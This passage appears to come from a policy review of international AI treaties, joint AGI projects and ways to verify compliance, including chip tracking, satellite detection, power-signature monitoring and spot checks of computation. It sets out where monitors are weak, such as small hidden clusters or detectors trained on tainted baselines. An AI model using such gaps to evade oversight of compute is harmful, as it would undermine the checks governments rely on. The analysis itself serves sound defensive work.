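An international office would class each restricted activity as either controlled or prohibited. Controlled work could continue under monitoring. Governments would have to punish prohibited work and could not allow anyone to fund, publish or teach it. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for a specific task, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

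The authors call these restrictions narrow and hope they would do little damage outside AI, but within AI they would be very broad. Much of academic machine learning is aimed at making training more efficient, and a ban on teaching would affect ordinary university courses. The legal precedents are not encouraging. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped its best-known case, against the magazine *The Progressive*, in 1979.

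Still, there is a case for some restriction on research, because a ban with a fixed threshold lasts a few years at most if research continues freely. Miotti's draft defines "algorithmic improvement" but does not restrict it, and relies on its yearly review to lower the threshold. That could work for a short pause, but not over the decades that Scher and colleagues have in mind.

A newer weakness of research limits is that people may no longer do all the research. Scher and colleagues would let existing models keep running, partly because in August 2025 those models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much by themselves. The models that a treaty would leave running in 2027 are much stronger. According to Lorica, Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. A government can forbid a scientist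 to work on a subject, but to enforce the same rule on models, it would have to examine what they are doing for their users. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such controls would be more invasive, and use this as an argument for acting early.

### What each design gives up

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would require the world to forgo the benefits of stronger general-purpose AI, perhaps for decades. They also acknowledge that the United States would give up its lead, industry and financial markets would take losses, inspections could expose secrets, and an authoritarian government could abuse the new powers to monitor chips and researchers. They argue that a race could leave one to ten people in control of superintelligence, which they consider a greater danger to freedom than such abuse. Readers who think superintelligence is distant or probably safe have little reason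 to accept these drawbacks.

Even so, the halt would leave many present harms in place. People could still use existing models for fraud, surveillance or cyberattacks, and employers could still replace workers with them. Miotti's ban on possession would make it illegal to use the strongest of these models, but people would also lose the benefits they already get from them. The limits in Scher and colleagues' draft would not cover a specialised model that is dangerous in one field and needs little computation. Miotti's draft could, because it bans highly dangerous systems of any size, but it gives no test for how dangerous a system must be. The institutes in the conditional treaty could add other criteria to their threshold to cover such models, if they knew what to look for.

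The conditional treaty costs industry less because most projects could continue, but governments would be betting that the tests reveal a danger while there is still time to pause. The paper also leaves out unemployment, environmental damage and inequality, since the proposals it reviews were not designed for these problems.

Belfield's plan restricts developers in compliant countries the least, so it also provides the least protection from them. A certified country could train a model of any size if its regulators considered the model safe. He thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely than one that includes it, but excluding China would leave a major AI power outside the standards. He also concedes that export restrictions encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and algorithms that need less computation. Such algorithms would weaken his agreement because he assumes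 that frontier AI will continue to need enormous numbers of chips.

The drafts also disagree about whether anyone should be exempt from the limits. Miotti would let an international agency lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Other proposals in the review would let a joint international laboratory train models that everyone else is barred from training. The conditional treaty rejects this exemption.

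## Joint projects that would build advanced AI together

Several researchers want a group of states to own any laboratory that a treaty exempts from the limits on everyone else. The states would own it through a consortium, whose members pool money, hardware, staff or models for a common AI purpose and share control of it. The usual goal is to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as the most capable people at nearly all economically useful mental work. Governments would know what the leading project was doing because they owned part of it.

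No such consortium has built AGI or holds a monopoly on trying. The table compares four designs.

| Proposal | What members pay in | Where the computers stand | Who may use the models | Private competitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multinational AGI Consortium | Collective support, with no payment scheme | One isolated site in a neutral country | Its own researchers at first; members share the benefits | Banned above 10^24 FLOP |
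| Allied partnership | Money, chips, energy and staff | United States | Users in member countries | Legal, but behind the project in the queue for chips |
| CERN for AI | Public money and screened company funding | One to five computing sites | Participating governments and companies | May build on the public research |
| Intelsat for AGI | Capital, in proportion to equity | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Members decide by vote; complying outsiders get restricted access | Frontier training banned outside the project |

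### The Multinational AGI Consortium

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose making one institution the world's only legal developer of advanced AI. They suggest limiting everyone else's training runs to 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as in Miotti's draft treaty. Member states would make cloud companies block larger runs and would stop exporting AI chips to non-member countries. *Taking control* (2023) explains that such a cap would let MAGIC do its research without being drawn into a race.

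MAGIC's researchers would begin by experimenting with the strongest existing type of model, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, rather than building a larger one. They would try to design systems that were equally capable but provably safe, and would move on to stronger systems only if they succeeded. The first products would probably be specialised scientific tools, for example in medicine, which MAGIC could give to all members at little extra cost.

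The site would be cut off from the internet. It might be in Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Staff would work in separate compartments, face prison for disclosing secrets and accept a ban on similar work after leaving. Any state could join the moratorium, but few people would be cleared to see the most advanced research, so a small country might give up its own AI industry without any of its citizens having access to that work. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge this conflict between inclusion and security. They also concede that a single laboratory may make slower progress on safety than several, and suggest a network of fewer than ten as an alternative.

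Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how much each member would pay or how members would vote, and they leave political feasibility aside. There is also a basic objection to exempting MAGIC from the cap. The cap exists because nobody knows how to control stronger models, and a treaty organisation would not know either. Hausenloy and colleagues can reply that MAGIC would stop whenever it could not prove a system safe. But MAGIC would be judging its own proofs, while governments that had closed down their companies' projects waited for results.

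### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes a project to build frontier AI, as well as an agency and a chip agreement that would regulate other developers. The project's members would be the United States, allies such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU countries, and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC, Microsoft and OpenAI. His main model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which a partner's tier reflects its payments, access to technology, chance to bid for subcontracts and place in the queue for aircraft.

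He expects a leading computing cluster to cost hundreds of billions of dollars eventually, but members would at first agree only to buy the next generation of AI chips, build one cluster and train one model. If this pilot went well, they would decide every year or two whether to pay for the next stage. Allies could also contribute chip-making equipment, researchers and cheap electricity.

Users in member countries might use the finished model through a central online service. Or the project could send the weights to licensed companies or agencies in each country, with monitoring to prevent copying and dangerous fine-tuning. Belfield compares this to a central plant that enriches uranium and ships the fuel to power stations.

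Under his proposal, chip makers would sell their best chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project, which would pass older chips on to licensed firms. He would not ban private frontier training, but this arrangement would come close to a ban for a company with no other supplier.

The allies would get little formal control. Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others, whose main leverage would be the threat to leave with their money and resources. The F-35 programme is a discouraging precedent for a partner in dispute with Washington. The United States removed Turkey from it in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, although Turkey had helped pay for the aircraft and made parts for it.

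### CERN and the European proposals

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the most popular model for a joint AI project. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 because accelerators had become too expensive for most of them to build alone. Each member pays according to its national income but has one vote in the governing council. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of the budget.

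CERN buys mainly from firms in its member states and compares each country's share of the contracts with its share of the contributions. The lowest bidder that meets the specification normally wins. But if that bidder comes from a country that gets its fair share, CERN can let a firm from a country that gets less than its fair share match the price, provided the firm's original bid was within 20% of the lowest. Members get some of their money back through contracts, at little cost to the laboratory.

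CERN's founding convention bars military work and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available. Few governments would accept either rule for frontier AI, which is why Belfield prefers the fighter programme. He still admires how CERN's members decide on one machine at a time, though progress can stall between machines. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, reports that the scientific case for the next collider is settled but the funding is not. Belfield's later clusters would cost many times more, although AI, unlike a collider, could earn some of the money back.

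*Building CERN for AI*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, proposes a laboratory controlled by European states and trusted partners such as Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Two independent expert boards would advise on its mission and the deployment of its models, and tiers of membership would protect sensitive technology. The report recommends setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, the type of EU body that already buys shared supercomputers. An earlier CFG report calls for a single centre for researchers, with the computers elsewhere, and would let companies help fund the project after rigorous screening. Such a laboratory would give its members expertise and a model of their own, but no power over OpenAI or Google.

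### How Intelsat worked

Intelsat, which ran the first global system of communications satellites, sold a commercial service and so had to deal with profits and competitors. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, traces its history. The United States had the technology and money to build the system alone, but it chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and feared that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries.

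The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. Members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return, they received a share of the profits and free access to technical information and inventions. COMSAT, a private company created by Congress, managed the system and hired other companies to build the satellites. Members' firms received contracts in proportion to the members' investment only if their price and quality were competitive.

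Votes were based on expected use, measured by international telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1%. That share shrank as new members joined, but it could not fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement dropped to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement, so the Europeans could not block a decision indefinitely. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

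Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached global coverage in 1969. Permanent agreements that took effect in 1973 capped the American vote at 40% and moved management from COMSAT to Intelsat by 1979. Domestic and regional satellites and fibre-optic cables then took some of its business. Competition forced prices down in rich countries, and because Intelsat could not charge poor countries more, they got the lower prices too. Rich members lost interest, the Cold War ended, and Intelsat became a private company in 2001. A small intergovernmental body remained to see that the company kept serving all countries.

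### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a tentative design based on this history. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would provide 52% of the capital, and the other eight founders would together provide 15%. The project would reserve 10% of the equity for countries that stop training frontier models and sell the remaining 23% to other countries, companies and individuals.

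The project could contract an existing developer, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to build the models, but members would ban frontier training outside the project. The United States could settle most questions alone, but releasing weights, deploying a model or setting its basic goals would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. To guard against an American takeover, leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights.

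The Europeans accepted Intelsat's interim terms partly because they expected to negotiate better ones later, when their own technology had improved. Forethought's draft also provides for permanent terms, but only five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. The most important decisions may have been made by then, so an ally would be wise to judge the deal by its interim terms.

### What a share of the votes is worth

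When votes follow contributions, a member's share of the votes can differ a good deal from its power. Suppose four members, A, B, C and D, hold 40, 25, 20 and 15% of the votes, and a decision needs 67%. No two of them can reach that figure, since even A and B have only 65%. The winning coalitions are:

| Coalition | Votes | Members whose departure would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 85% | A, B and C |
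| A, B, D | 80% | A, B and D |
| A, C, D | 75% | A, C and D |
| A, B, C, D | 100% | A |

A has a veto, because the other three hold only 60% together. B, C and D are each decisive in two coalitions, so they have equal power even though their shares differ and B has paid two thirds more than D. The Banzhaf index, a standard measure of voting power, takes the number of coalitions in which each member is decisive and divides it by the total for all members, which is ten here. A gets 40% of the power and the others get 20% each.

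Lowering the threshold slightly, to 65%, would let A and B pass a decision by themselves. The index would then give A 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each. Alliances also matter. Under the original rule, if B and C always voted together, D's vote would never make a difference. In the early European Economic Community, Luxembourg held one of the 17 weighted votes in the Council. A decision needed 12 votes and every other member had an even number, so Luxembourg's vote could never decide the outcome.

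Forethought's design has a weakness because it gives votes only to countries. If companies and individuals bought the whole 23% on offer, countries would hold the other 77%, and the American 52% would amount to 67.5% of the votes. The United States would then satisfy the two-thirds rule alone, unless the treaty fixed its voting share separately. Its partners would have to rely on the second rule, which requires six of the nine founders to agree.

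### Concentrated power and theft

Belfield admits that his proposed partnership might reduce the number of Western frontier projects from about four to one. He argues that rising costs are concentrating AI development anyway, and that a government would find it harder to misuse a project in secret if allies and companies had to know about it. Forethought expects members to insist on checks and balances because each would fear the others.

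These arguments are stronger for relations among the members than for relations with outside countries. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that other countries might restrain a single leading state by threatening war or withholding chip-making equipment. Outside countries would have much less leverage over a consortium that already included the makers of that equipment.

A single project would also hold the model most worth stealing. When Belfield wrote in 2024, no AI company met the third of five security levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. None could therefore be expected to stop criminal gangs, let alone a capable state. A government could impose vetting, windowless offices and a ban on personal phones, but many researchers would rather work elsewhere. Including allies would also mean vetting more people. Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen who worked on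 the Manhattan Project, passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union.

Belfield ranks an allied project as less secure than a national one but more secure than private companies. That seems reasonable if the companies stop training comparable models, but if they continue, the joint project gives thieves one more target.

### Speed and excluded rivals

Forethought's project would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner, but the project would have a large enough lead to pause for some months at a dangerous stage without being overtaken. Governments would have to use that lead to slow down, and they might well not after spending hundreds of billions of dollars and receiving intelligence reports of a rival close behind. MAGIC avoids this problem in principle by banning anyone else from competing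 to build AGI, but it relies entirely on everyone obeying the ban.

China is the hardest case for any American-led project. Belfield considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable because of the risk of espionage. He recognises that a rival which expects to lose the race can accept American dominance, negotiate or make threats. In his view, an allied project would frighten China less than a purely American one, since the United States would struggle to recruit its allies for a secret first strike. The project could also share edited versions of its risk assessments with China. Chinese leaders may not be reassured while the same allies are restricting their access to chips.

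Forethought's proposal offers outsiders more. Countries that stopped frontier training would get cheap access to models, trade in AI products, some equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. China could join, and Forethought leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier, so Taiwan would not have a founder's say despite its chip industry. The promise about sovereignty would be very difficult to enforce because the members would be the only owners of AGI.

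Exclusion can affect friendly countries too. Switzerland, which shares CERN's site with France, is outside the EU. Swissinfo reports that non-profit groups in Brussels think a major European AI initiative will succeed only if it includes non-EU countries.

### Projects with money

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission, according to the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). They will combine public computing capacity with private investment in an AI research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) describes it as non-profit and reports private commitments of €800 million over five years. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports initial funding of over €1 billion, with work expected to begin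 in the second quarter of 2027.

A billion euros is small by frontier standards. At 2025 prices, it would buy fewer than 40,000 H100s, about 2% of the computing hardware that OpenAI was using at the end of that year. EFAI's announced purpose is to do research and rely less on American and Chinese suppliers. Its members will presumably know what their own laboratory is training, but owning it gives them no right to inspect anyone else's.

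EFAI is also not meant to slow AI development. At the close of the Paris conference where the governments launched it, President Macron said Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and could win the race, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. EFAI adds a competitor to that race, unlike MAGIC, which would leave only one.

Other European money goes into infrastructure and industry. The EU plans to build large computing centres for training AI (Euronews, *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies*, 2026), at a cost of about €30 billion (Xinhua, *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*, November 2026). Separately, 19 EU countries plan to direct more than €10 billion to industrial AI (Krempl, *Europe’s billion-euro offensive*, 2026). An opinion article in Science|Business, *The European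 Commission is playing with words*, argues that the Commission has borrowed CERN's name for lesser initiatives and calls on a coalition of states to build a real CERN for AI. EFAI is closer to such a project in form, though not yet in size.

In February 2026 the European Commission also opened a competition to train one frontier system, which it announced in *Turning strategy into action* (2026). The main support is computing power, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* (2026). The winner was EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that the consortium plans an openly available model with more than 400 billion weights that works in all 24 official EU languages.

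Training a model with 400 billion weights on about 4.2 trillion word fragments takes 10^25 FLOP, unless the model uses only some of its weights at a time. Developers now commonly train models on more data than that. If EUROPA's model were too, it would fall under the extra duties in the AI Act, and the Commission would have to supervise a developer that it had selected and supplied with computing power.

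## How compliance could be verified

Verification is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Governments would need it to learn what laboratories outside a joint project were training. The evidence on how to do this for AI comes from research papers, small experiments and older arms control agreements.

Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that inspectors must control the computing power of anyone who has enough of it to break an agreement. This gives the inspectors three tasks.

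| Task | Inputs | Steps | Output | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep monitored facilities within the rules | Declared data centres and their operators' accounts of what the chips run | Compare the accounts with inspections, camera footage and measurements; switch off whatever nobody can check | Evidence of compliance, or grounds for a shutdown | Tools for checking chips while they work are unfinished |
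| Bring new chips under monitoring | Records from chip factories and packaging plants | Follow each chip from the factory to a monitored facility; refuse other transfers | Register of every new chip | Chips can go missing on the way |
| Find chips that nobody declared | Sales records, building permits, satellite images, electricity data, informants | List possible sites, confirm them, inspect them | Hidden sites to monitor or dismantle | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |

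The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus mainly on monitored facilities. Inspectors also have the most evidence to examine there, but even perfect inspections of declared sites would miss a violation at an undeclared one.

### Following new chips

A chip register would work like the accounts that nuclear inspectors keep of uranium and plutonium. The factory would give each chip an identifier, and every later holder would report receiving it, up to the data centre that installs it. This is practical because there are few factories. According to Ansari, fewer than two dozen could make chips of the relevant generations in 2023. Koopmanschap and Barten propose stopping production at any factory that inspectors could not monitor.

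Inspectors could check an installed chip's location remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge that only that chip can answer and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 4 milliseconds means the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. The method gives only a maximum distance, so it could show that a chip had not left a region, but not which building it was in or who was using it.

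The United States could try out such methods now, because it already wants to know where its exported chips end up. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) recommends using export enforcement as a test bed for later AI agreements. Besides location checks, it discusses comparing a buyer's declared use with its line of business, and auditing how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer. But a treaty between the United States and China would require both countries to open their own data centres to outsiders, which export enforcement does not require of the exporter. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how each country would check the other's domestic tracking.

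They think the tracking task can be solved today because nobody could build a factory for frontier chips in secret. That could change if much simpler chips became good enough for someone to break the agreement with them. Even then, they expect a chip factory to be easier to find than a data centre.

### Finding undeclared chips

Governments would declare most existing chips when they joined an agreement, and inspectors would then have to look for the rest. Epoch AI's counts, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, are the best public indication of how hard that search would be. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them, and attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to a mix of smaller known companies and unknown owners.

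Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these chips too, leaving around a million unaccounted for. A million chips is also their rough upper limit for the largest hidden cluster, and is not much smaller than the fleet Anthropic was using at the end of 2025.

An inspector can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch AI identified the facilities housing about 3 million of the chips, or only 15%. A determined search could find more, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites that it could confirm from public sources. An intelligence service would also have informants and intercepted communications.

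Satellites find data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and needs far more cooling than an ordinary building of the same size. In one test, a program that examined satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 has no distinctive exterior.

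A treaty's compute threshold determines which of these sites matter. The table assumes that chips reach half of the H100's 10^15 operations per second.

| H100-equivalents at the site | Power | Detection from outside, without concealment | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Reliable | 23 days | 6 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly reliable | 231 days | 2.3 days |
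| 1,000 | 1 MW | Poor | 6.3 years | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Very poor | 63 years | 231 days |

At a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a hidden site would need thousands of chips to break the agreement in a reasonable time, and inspectors would have a fair chance of finding it. At 10^24, a few hundred chips would be enough, and inspectors would have many more possible sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary commercial customers use as much electricity as the smallest of these data centres.

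Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as thresholds drop. Inspectors could still follow known chips under a lower threshold, although it costs more, but those looking for unknown chips would lose the signs that lead them to a site. Concealment makes the search harder at every size, and Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They also acknowledge that their figure for what satellites can reliably find rests on a single analysis.

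If tracking ensured that every new chip went to a monitored facility, a hidden stock could not grow, and inspectors would only have to find the chips that existed when the agreement began. Those chips would also wear out and fall behind newer ones.

### Checks inside a declared data centre

Inspectors at a declared site can count the chips, compare them with the register, look at the wiring and question the staff. Cameras and seals can cover the time between visits. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that such simple methods, combined with digital records, would make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. But inspectors need some evidence of the computation itself to tell whether chips are training a new model or answering users' questions with an existing one (inference).

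Electricity use provides part of that evidence, because training and inference draw power in different patterns. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one Nvidia H200 chip, using a probe clamped to its power supply to record 23.4 hours of current. The study fitted a statistical model only to recordings of permitted work, so that the model would flag anything unlike them. The model flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training, even when the training was disguised. In a continuous test, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

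That is an impressive result for a single chip, but one false alarm every 8.8 hours on each of 10,000 chips would mean more than 1,100 an hour. A real system would have to combine the signals, for instance by looking for many chips that change behaviour together. The method also depends on an accurate recording of permitted work. When the recording left out a permitted activity, the model raised constant alarms, which inspectors would notice. When the recording included prohibited training, the model could miss later training without any warning, so inspectors would have to control the conditions during recording. Kimpson used a small model and did not test the method against an operator who kept adapting to the detector.

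Network traffic is another source of evidence. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that copies all data entering or leaving a cluster, records the time, and computes a hash of the data. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data but can't be used to reconstruct it. If inspectors later ask about a particular hour, the operator has to produce data that matches the stored fingerprints. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that taps on a data centre's outside connections would add less than 0.01% to the centre's initial cost. Traffic among the chips inside is much heavier, and he expects monitoring it would have to begin gradually.

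Fingerprints show that the operator has not changed its records, but not that the records describe the computation correctly. Inspectors can check this by repeating some of the work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from MIRI, the institute behind the halt treaty, proposes combining such checks with network taps. The operator commits to a complete record, and inspectors choose pieces of the work at random to repeat. To keep confidential data in the building, they rerun these pieces on isolated computers at the site and wipe the computers afterwards. The system could use existing components, but guards and inspectors would have to make sure that nobody had bypassed it.

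Random selection keeps the cost down. If a fraction f of the records is false and inspectors repeat n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of the records are false, inspectors who repeat the work behind 300 randomly chosen records have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record, but they need to repeat about 3,000 for the same chance if only 0.1% are false. A large data centre needs few more repetitions than a small one, because the number required barely depends on the total number of records. These figures assume that the operator cannot predict which records will be chosen and that repeating the work always exposes a false record. In practice, identical work on different chips can give slightly different results because of rounding, so inspectors have to decide how much difference to accept.

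Repeating parts of a training run can provide a more formal proof of how a model was trained. Ansari describes protocols in which the operator regularly saves the model's weights, stores their hashes with a verifier and logs the data used between saves. An inspector picks two consecutive versions, repeats the training between them and checks that the result matches the later version. This can expose a false account of a declared run, but inspectors would also need power and network measurements to detect runs the operator never logged. Nobody has yet shown that these protocols are secure against a determined cheater. A mathematical proof that reveals nothing about the model would be more elegant, but it takes far too much computation for a large training run.

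Checking how people use finished models is harder still. A model can become more capable after training if it gets tools or more computing time for each answer. A second review, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), assessed 20 ways to monitor or control this kind of use. The underlying technology for 15 of them was already in commercial production, but Ansari found none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself, the case a treaty between great powers would have to cover.

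### Checking a claim without seeing secrets

Suppose one government claims that a new model has passed an agreed safety test. A rival wants proof, but the first government will not hand over the model, and the rival will not hand over its test questions. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a procedure that could satisfy both:

1. During training, monitored hardware produces hashes of the data, code and weights, and the rival keeps the hashes.
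2. Later, the first government takes the files to a neutral data centre that both sides guard, and the rival brings its test.
3. Computers there hash the files again to confirm that they are the originals.
4. The computers run the test with code that both sides have inspected, and release only the agreed result.

The rival might learn that the model scored below a limit without seeing the model's weights. The rival's test questions would also stay secret, which matters because a test on biological weapons can contain dangerous information, and because a developer that knew the questions could prepare the model for them. Negotiators would probably also have to limit how many claims each side could check, since answers that are harmless individually can reveal a secret when combined.

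Nobody has built a neutral data centre of this kind, but chip makers already sell a simpler technology, confidential computing, which hides data even from the owner of the computer that processes it. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for ordinary commercial models but would not rely on it against a serious attack by the United States or China.

### Field trials

The most advanced trial so far used confidential computing and PySyft, software written by the non-profit OpenMined, to test a commercial model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Singapore's AI safety institute and the non-profit evaluator AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

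The trial shows that two organisations with real secrets can carry out a test together. But it ran in Google's own cloud, and a rival government would be very unlikely to accept a test on premises owned by the company under examination. The trial also covered only one model, which Google chose to submit, so it did not test ways of finding models that a developer keeps hidden.

OpenMined, Anthropic and the British institute ran an earlier trial. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes it as a small pilot that used an open-source model in place of Anthropic's own, so it tested the procedure without putting any real secret at risk. The trial's reputation is slightly inflated, since Harack cites it as evidence that organisations can check private data in this way and that the method could be used at scale today.

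Engineers have also begun to test ways to monitor whole servers. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by the hardware company Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with repeated computation on a rack of H200s. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the start-up will use two servers, each with eight H100s, to test three claims, including where the computation takes place. A government-funded team at the host institute will try to defeat the system without showing Lucid its plan, and the results will be public even if they are bad. Both projects are at an early stage and have not announced results.

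Perrigo (2026), in the Time article *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the field as still a small group of engineers. It may soon have more money because, according to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development.

### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari's April 2026 review covers 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them or enforcing rules. He rated each on a four-level scale. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version can be ready years before a secure one.

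| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' billing records, coarse power monitoring, trade data, physical inspection, export controls |
| Needs engineering work | Chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers, location checks by signal delay |
| Needs research | Counters on the chip that record FLOP, proof of training, remote off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only with several governments' cryptographic signatures |

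The mechanisms that work today mostly help governments regulate their own companies. A regulator can demand billing records from a cloud company, but a rival government has no reason to believe those records. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are generally the least ready. He considers six essential for a treaty with its own verification body. Two of them, physical inspection and controls on the chip supply chain, are at least partly available. The other four need research: FLOP counters, proof of training, a guarded processor that would oversee each AI chip, and off-switches.

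Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such features and another 4 years to get them into enough data centres. If they had started in April 2026, they would finish between October 2031 and April 2034. He thinks the concentration of chip manufacturing, which would make it possible to impose the features on everyone, could erode by about 2032 on a pessimistic view or 2036 on an optimistic one. On the pessimistic view, only the fastest schedule would finish in time.

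The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and classified programmes may be further along. Ansari also requires only that tampering with the hardware leave evidence inspectors could find, as with the IAEA's seals, not that tampering be impossible.

People who agree on these facts still disagree about whether a treaty has to wait for better tools. AI Frontiers argues that inspectors with simple tools could start now. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report led by Harack, finds that states could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert who relied heavily on AI for the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification*, writes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that better tools would let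 them reopen. Inspectors can easily confirm that a building has no power, but it is much harder to confirm that a working data centre is only serving customers. The unfinished technology therefore affects how much computing states would have to give up under an agreement more than whether they could verify it, provided that they can find the data centres.

### Limits on research

The halt treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which leaves far fewer physical traces than a large training run. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check such restrictions. Eight are for finding secret projects, twelve for watching declared organisations, five for checking what declared chips do, and three for keeping dangerous models and methods from spreading. Five of the 28 are not really verification. Educating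 researchers about the rules, for example, may prevent violations but does not detect them.

Research is hard to check because it can start with little hardware. Scher cites a study which found that developers had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents for about half of the new methods behind the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The halt treaty would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored, so even perfect compliance with its hardware limit would not have exposed that work. Researchers can also record ideas in a notebook or share them in conversation, and governments may disagree about whether an experiment improves general-purpose AI or only some permitted application.

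Scher thinks several things would help inspectors. The people who can advance frontier AI probably number in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for governments to know who many of them are. A ban would deter most of them. His informal and admittedly speculative guess is that effort would fall to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, so a secret group would eventually want a big cluster to test them on. If inspectors reviewed the code for every large training run, they could look for methods that nobody had published or declared.

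Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for detecting secret projects. The US financial regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also ask to search a suspected site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever done so.

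Declared organisations could have auditors on the premises. The US nuclear regulator has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Scher prefers automated checks where possible, with an AI system that reads a company's code and reports only suspected violations. The inspectors would then have to be sure that the system had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it. They might also be using AI to police research into more capable AI.

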